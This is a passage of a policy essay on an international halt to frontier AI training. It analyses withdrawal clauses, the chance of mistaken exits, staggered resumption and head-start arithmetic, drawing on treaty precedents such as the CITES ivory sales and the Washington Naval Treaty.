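The argument works for a state that leaves because of an outsider, but the same four months would apply to a state that leaves by mistake or for profit. A leading AI power would not need to build anything, because a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that had been running existing models could perform 10²⁴ operations, the whole of the MIRI drafts' cap, in under six hours. The other members would have four months, instead of a year, to talk it out of leaving.

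But a longer notice period does not make it easier for the leaver's rivals to keep up. If China gave notice two weeks after the United States, it would leave the treaty two weeks after the United States did, whether the notice period was four months or twelve. The treaty could remove this gap by letting any other member leave on the same date as the first, which would also weaken the incentive to give notice first.

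Finke accepts that a longer notice period would be possible if the members could reliably monitor large-scale computing everywhere. The two designs could also be combined, with twelve months' notice as the rule and four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a facility capable of exceeding the cap. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty supports this only for about its first 14 years, before Japan could end it for everyone.

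### The chance that somebody leaves

The more states that can leave the halt and resume training, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but each judges the step's value with some error. The step happens if even one member judges it good, so the most optimistic member decides.

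If each of N states has a probability p of wrongly leaving in a given year, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one leaves is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of ten capable states has a 5% chance of withdrawing, the chance that at least one withdraws is 40%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of states and the length of the halt.

| Capable states | Yearly chance for each | At least one leaves within a year | Within five years |
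|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 92% |

Nobody knows the real probability. Withdrawals are generally uncommon. A 2005 study that Helfer describes counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and only 3.5% of the agreements had any. But few of those agreements restricted anything as valuable as frontier AI. States also have selfish reasons to leave, which the model omits.

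But governments' errors would not be independent. If all ten relied on the same misleading report, they would tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where they always erred together, the chance of any exit in a year would be only 5%, and any exit would involve all ten. The five landmine withdrawals, prompted by one war, suggest that exits come in groups.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group hold back from acting alone. To judge when to hold back, they suggest that a government about to leave ask what it means that the others, facing the same question, have stayed. Suppose leaving is beforehand as likely to be right as wrong, ten governments are each right 70% of the time, and only one favours leaving. By the voting formula used earlier, the odds are then about 880 to one that leaving is a mistake.

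This advice is less useful to a government with evidence that the others lack. If its spies had found a covert data centre, it might be the only government that wanted to leave and still be right. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, rejects the general case against acting alone and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. In an AI halt, the lone government could often resolve the disagreement by showing inspectors its evidence, if it was willing to reveal how the evidence was obtained.

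The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. If ten states can each block the end of a halt and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A treaty that combines unanimity with easy exit risks both errors, and one can lead to the other, because a state that has waited years for a single holdout to change its mind has a better excuse for leaving.

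### Easy exits and hard ones

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments can't know how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join, and accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when it goes badly. A lawful way out also gives them less reason to stay in and cheat secretly. But if exit is too easy, a state can leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, invest less in making the treaty work.

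It is less clear that a short notice period attracts members. Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. A long period binds the state that signs, but it also protects that state from sudden exits by others. That protection could matter more than the lost flexibility in an AI halt, where states may mainly fear a rival's exit. But environmental treaties rarely threaten a state's security, so the study is only modest evidence about an AI halt.

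The two leading powers may want different terms. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting a costly exit, because it could expect a better deal later. It will therefore often ask for an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. China might take this position if it expected its chip industry to catch up, as might the United States if it expected its lead to widen.

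Leaving also has consequences that no exit clause mentions. Using data on treaties registered with the UN, Schmidt finds that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. This might deter a country that depends on many such agreements, but it seems unlikely to deter a government that thinks superintelligence is within reach.

On balance, the case for making exit hard is stronger here than in most treaties, because one wrong departure could do irreversible harm and because Article 60 already lets states respond to cheating by other members. But exit can't be so hard that neither the United States nor China will join. A long notice period looks like a better compromise than requiring a departing state to surrender all its large chip clusters, which a great power would probably refuse to promise or fail to carry out.

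### Threatening to leave

A state can benefit from an exit clause without leaving. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined after pressing for changes. Helfer recounts that in the 1990s the United States and the European Communities left the earlier world trade agreement, which had given developing countries special benefits, and joined its replacement. Developing countries had to accept all of the new agreement or lose the old arrangement with their largest trading partners.

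A state's threat to leave an AI halt is believable if the state would be better off outside it, even after the others had responded. Suppose a collapse of the halt would be worth $2 billion a month to one major power and would cost the other members $4 billion a month. The others would gain by paying it anything between $2 billion and $4 billion a month to stay, and an even split of the gain gives $3 billion. If the major power would also lose from the collapse, and the others know this, it should get nothing. But if it can convince them that it underestimates the danger, they may pay it to stay even though it would never leave.

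Members may offer a state a policy concession instead of money to keep it from withdrawing. Suppose a council needs 11 votes out of 15 to raise the cap, and a United States proposal to raise it gets only four. The United States then gives notice of withdrawal. The other members may decide that a higher cap with American inspections is better than no American participation, and raise it. One state's preference would then have decided the result, even though the treaty still contained the 11-vote rule.

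A state can normally take back its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, so giving notice is a low-risk way to open negotiations. North Korea did this in 1993. A small penalty would discourage it. For example, a state could lose its vote on the cap from the day it gives notice until a year after it takes the notice back.

### Agreeing on a response in advance

Without a clause on how to respond to a withdrawal, the remaining members would struggle to act together. A lawful exit isn't a breach, so Article 60 wouldn't apply, and suspending the whole treaty would need every remaining party's consent. Members that no longer felt safe would probably leave one by one.

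A collective response clause could require the other parties to meet within, say, two weeks of any notice of withdrawal. The withdrawing state would have no vote. The others could decide by a two-thirds majority whether to keep the halt, change its cap or suspend it on the day of the exit. If they didn't agree, the halt would continue for everyone else. This would give a worried government a reason to wait for the meeting before giving notice itself.

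The clause could also cut off the leaving state's supply of new chips, the penalty suggested earlier for states that refuse a lower cap. At the recent growth rate in computing power of about 3.3-fold a year, a country that received no new chips for a year would end the year with about 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. This would hurt even the United States, since a Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading chips. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and might not dare to take part in the cutoff.

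Punishing every exit the same way would be unfair to a state that left because another had cheated, and might make states less willing to join. The clause could exempt such a state if inspectors confirmed the cheating, and cut off chips to the cheater instead. It could also require a state to report its suspicions before giving notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues' draft already has a fast procedure for handling such reports. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the council then calls for an inspection, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

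But the two-member council can order that inspection only by consensus. If the United States or China suspected the other of a secret training run, the suspected state could veto the inspection, and the other might see no choice but to leave. Taking away the suspected state's vote on inspections of its own territory would remove one of the most likely reasons for a major power to withdraw.

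## Resuming at different times in different countries

A state that withdraws from the agreement resumes without the others' consent. The parties could also agree to let one country resume before the rest. They might do this because one government already has a licensing agency, inspectors in its data centres and laboratories secure enough to prevent the theft of a new model, while another has none of these. Or they might want to watch one supervised project for a year before anyone else trains a larger model.

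Someone would have to approve each country's request to resume. The council could vote on every request, but rivals could then reject a country for reasons unrelated to safety. Alternatively, the treaty could list the requirements and let inspectors certify each country that met them. Certification is fairer, but it works only if the requirements are right. Under either system, a country shouldn't approve its own request, because other countries would share the danger.

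Finke assumes that everyone else would stay under the original limits if the first to resume were the globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest. Members would no longer fear that another member would overtake them, so they could spend more on safety. But Finke warns that such a project might need unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member.

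### How big a head start is

A country's head start has two parts, the growth in the computation it uses for training and the improvement in what each operation achieves. If computation grows c-fold a year and efficiency e-fold, a country that resumes t years early gains a factor of

(c × e)^t.

Training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Efficiency is harder to measure, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If both rates held, a country that resumed a year before another would gain a 50-fold lead in effective computation (computation multiplied by efficiency).

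That may be too high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, although it measures the cost of running models, not training them. Multiplying the two factors may also count some progress twice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the innovations it tested made little difference. According to Epoch AI's summary, most of the measured gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger, so part of that gain comes from using more computation.

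Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests it could reach nine. But the Associated Press reported in September that China was closing the gap (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage difference on tests can't be converted directly into months.

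The table takes seven months as the lead and assumes that the halt preserves it.

| Yearly efficiency gain | US lead today | US lead if it resumes a year early | China's lead if it resumes a year early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 38× | 3× |
| 3× | 5× | 73× | 3× |
| 10× | 10× | 490× | 5× |
| 50× | 25× | 6,300× | 10× |

The best guess is that if the United States resumed one year before China, its lead would grow from tenfold to nearly 500-fold. If China resumed seven months before the United States, the two would be roughly level, so Washington would be unlikely to agree to that.

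AI development could also move faster in the first year after a halt than in a normal year, because the data centres would already exist. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at half speed for 90 days, it could perform about 5.8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 5,800 times the cap in the MIRI drafts.

Something like this may have happened inside OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and its unused computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but if the explanation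 is right, a country that resumed after a long halt might make a similar jump, and a rival still waiting would see only the result.

The second country would close part of the gap once it resumed, because copying methods is easier than inventing them and because it could have bought chips while it waited, if the treaty allowed that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model will fall about twentyfold in a year, with a range from twofold to 200-fold. A country starting a year late might then match the leader's first new model with a twentieth of the computation. But the leader would have had that year to improve on that model, and the estimate presumably depends on methods leaking or being public.

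### What the order does to the vote

Suppose a safe resumption on the same day would be worth 1 unit to each of two countries, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units for each. Each should then accept a risk of up to about 1%. If one country may resume first, and the lead is worth another 4 units to it, it should accept a risk of up to 4.8%. That country therefore has a reason to vote for resumption before the evidence is good enough for the other.

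If the other country loses 2 units by going last, a safe resumption still leaves it 1 unit worse off. It should therefore vote against resuming even if experts show that the first project carries no risk.

Compensation can solve the problem in this example. The first country gains 5 units from a safe resumption, so it could pay the second 3, leaving both 2 units better off. But if the second country lost 6 units by going last, it would need at least 5 to agree, which is the first country's entire gain. A military advantage may be like this, since one side loses whatever security the other gains. Money is therefore more likely to persuade a country that fears falling behind economically than one that fears its rival's weapons.

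Resuming also gives the first country a reason to keep the others waiting. If each approval needs 11 votes out of 15, the first country and four allies can stop the second from resuming. Under Scher and colleagues' consensus rule, the first country could do so alone. The parties should therefore settle the terms for every country before the first one resumes.

### The ivory ban and the countries that could sell

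CITES, the endangered species treaty, has lifted its 1989 ivory ban for some countries. In 1997 its members moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to a less restricted list, while the ban continued for elephants elsewhere. Such a change requires two thirds of the votes. Before the 1997 vote, a panel of experts assessed each country's elephant numbers, protection against poaching and control of the ivory trade.

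The three governments could each sell ivory only once, only to Japan and only from their own stores. African Wildlife Foundation's *Legal Ivory Sales End 9-Year Ban on Global Trade* reports that Namibia auctioned just over 12 tons in April 1999, Zimbabwe 20 and Botswana nearly 18, after a committee of CITES members approved the sales.

For the second sale, the members approved the sellers well before they had agreed on all the buyers. They accepted ivory from Botswana, Namibia and South Africa in 2002 and added Zimbabwe's in 2007. Japan was already an approved buyer. China set up a licensing system in 2004 that a CITES technical team found "demonstrably effective", but the committee refused China in 2005 because so much illegal ivory went there. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, record that China lost again in 2007 on a six–six vote and won approval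 in July 2008.

The auctions began in Namibia on 28 October 2008, according to TRAFFIC's *First ivory auction from southern Africa takes place* (2008). China bought 62 tons and Japan 45. The 2007 agreement, which the members reached by consensus, barred the four sellers from proposing another sale for nine years, which gave opponents of the trade something in return for letting these countries go first.

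Negotiators of an AI halt could copy the separate check on buyers, so that a country might qualify to train a larger model but not to share it with a government that had no safeguards against misuse.

### Did the second sale increase poaching?

Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to replace some of the illegal supply. But legal ivory could also make ivory more respectable to buyers and help smugglers pass off poached tusks as legal. Nobody could measure the effect of the 1999 sale because there were no earlier poaching data to compare with. CITES therefore set up a monitoring programme at 79 sites across Africa and Asia, where field workers recorded how many of the dead elephants they found had been killed illegally.

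Hsiang and Sekar compared each site with its own average and gave all sites equal weight. The illegal share of elephant deaths averaged 34% before 2008 and 50% afterwards. They estimate an immediate jump of 13 percentage points in 2008, with a standard error of five. They converted this to a poaching rate using the average number of elephants found dead from other causes, about 13 per site. The jump from 34% to 47% then implies that poached elephants rose from about seven per site to nearly 12, an increase of about 66%. Seizures of ivory leaving African countries also rose, from 4.8 to 8.4 per country a year, according to PBS.

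CITES' own technical advisers, the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group (2016), rejected the study. They found that poaching had been rising since 2006, with no jump in 2008 once they accounted for how many carcasses each site had reported. They also named other possible causes, such as the financial crisis and cheaper shipping, and noted that rhino poaching had risen without any legal sale. WWF also said the monitoring data did not support blaming the sale for the poaching crisis.

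The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Suppose poachers killed five of the ten elephants found dead at one site and 38 of the 190 at another. Weighting the sites equally puts the share killed illegally at 35%, while pooling the carcasses puts it at 21.5%. A site with only a few carcasses can easily distort the equal average. But if a drought killed another 200 elephants at the larger site, the pooled share would fall to 11% with no change in poaching. Hsiang and Sekar say that a drought at two Kenyan sites in 2009 distorted the official figures in this way.

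Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied in *La gestion globale des espèces menacées devrait être fondée sur des preuves*, circulated at the 2016 CITES conference, that the advisers' preferred method, correctly applied, gave virtually the same result as their own. They found no similar jump in 2008 in Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery and diamonds, or in the available data on rhino, tiger and leopard poaching. Shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a rise in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar also denied having claimed that the sale was the only cause.

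Hsiang and Sekar seem to have good answers to most of the rival explanations, so the sale may well have increased poaching. But there was only one sale, and because the world market is connected, there was no separate market for comparison. Members could find an analysis to cite whether they already opposed or supported the trade. Zimbabwe and Namibia asked to sell again in 2016, and the members refused. Mail & Guardian reported that approval would need a two-thirds majority.

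The dispute matters for an AI halt because the extra poaching, if there was any, was not confined to the countries that had qualified to sell. Allowing one country to resume training could similarly weaken the halt elsewhere. An inspector who found a large shipment of chips could no longer assume that it was illegal, and other governments might find it harder to explain to their companies why they still had to wait. The parties could agree in advance how to measure these effects and what result would stop the next country from resuming. They would also need an answer in much less than the eight years that passed between the second sale and this dispute over its effects.

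### Ten extra years for some, fewer battleships for others

The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries to delay their obligations by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the restricted chemicals per person per year. Their deadline for ending CFC use was 2010, compared with 1996 for industrial countries.

The delay benefited poorer countries by letting them keep using a product that richer ones had to give up. Under an AI halt, a country that waits longer is at a disadvantage. The developing countries also received money from the Protocol's fund and substitutes that others had already developed, and this help may be the better comparison. Countries that resume AI training late could likewise receive safety methods that the first country had tested. The numerical test is also worth copying, because a country could check for itself whether it qualified.

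The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set unequal limits with no date for ending them. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but got 60%, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had also read instructions from Tokyo that allowed the delegates to settle for 60%. A government negotiating how early it could resume relative to other countries would have to worry about the same kind of spying.

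The compensation did not settle the argument. Japan won better ratios for some smaller warships in 1930, then demanded equality. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. Finke notes that several parties had by then broken the agreement, in some cases only in spirit. Japan's plans for expansion in China would probably have strained the treaty even if the fleets had been equal. But the fixed ratio gave the treaty's opponents in Tokyo a simple grievance, and the treaty offered Japan no way to reach equality while remaining a party.

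### Making the wait acceptable

The easiest thing for the first country to offer is the use of its models. Other countries could then have better medicine and software without waiting for their own turn to train. They would still depend on the first country, which could keep its best model for itself or cut off access during a crisis.

Access could also undermine the halt through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training computation. If that ratio held for frontier models, a country still limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could copy most of the abilities of a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, so American companies would probably want the treaty to forbid distillation,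 while China might want the treaty to allow it.

In *AI 2040*, Plan A's open research lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would remove much of the advantage of resuming first, but publishing algorithms may not be enough. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The model improvements, which are algorithmic, account for about a third of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the balance could be different at the frontier. Even so, a treaty that relied on openness should cover training data as well as algorithms.

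If the first country shared everything except its chips, a late starter with enough chips of its own might be only one training run behind. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, which is roughly a threefold gap at a 50-fold yearly rate. But covert projects could also use the shared research. For a similar reason, Plan A advises against publishing the trained models.

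Joint ownership of the first project is attractive because no country would formally go first. But the host country could seize the computers, and its engineers would learn the most. The country with the most reason to block the plan would also have to be an owner. China would see MacAskill's proposed project as an American head start, because it has an American majority and no Chinese founder. To have a chance of Chinese support, the project would need Chinese engineers on its staff and a secure copy of each model outside American control.

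The parties could limit the wait by fixing a catch-up date. At the 50-fold rate, a six-month delay would give the first country a lead of about a factor of 7, compared with 2.7 for three months. The second country would resume on the agreed date unless a large majority found a new danger, in which case the first country would have to stop as well. This would prevent the first country from using a safety scare to keep the second waiting while it carried on. The treaty could also cap what the first country may train in the meantime. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would prevent it from using its existing data centres to get hundreds of times further ahead.

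Even so, neither the United States nor China is likely to agree to go second. If they resumed on the same day and under the same cap, neither would gain a head start that it didn't already have. But both would have to wait until the less prepared country was ready, and this problem gets much worse if the rule covers more countries. If each country has an 80% chance of being ready by a given year, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that two are both ready, but only an 11% chance that ten all are. So it makes more sense to require simultaneous resumption only of the United States and China, and let inspectors certify other countries one at a time.

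Simultaneous release is a weaker promise. One project would train the new model, and every party would get access to it on the same day. Until then, the developers could use the model to write code and design its successor, so they might be well ahead by the release date. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was using the new model before that date on chips that were also lawfully running older models.
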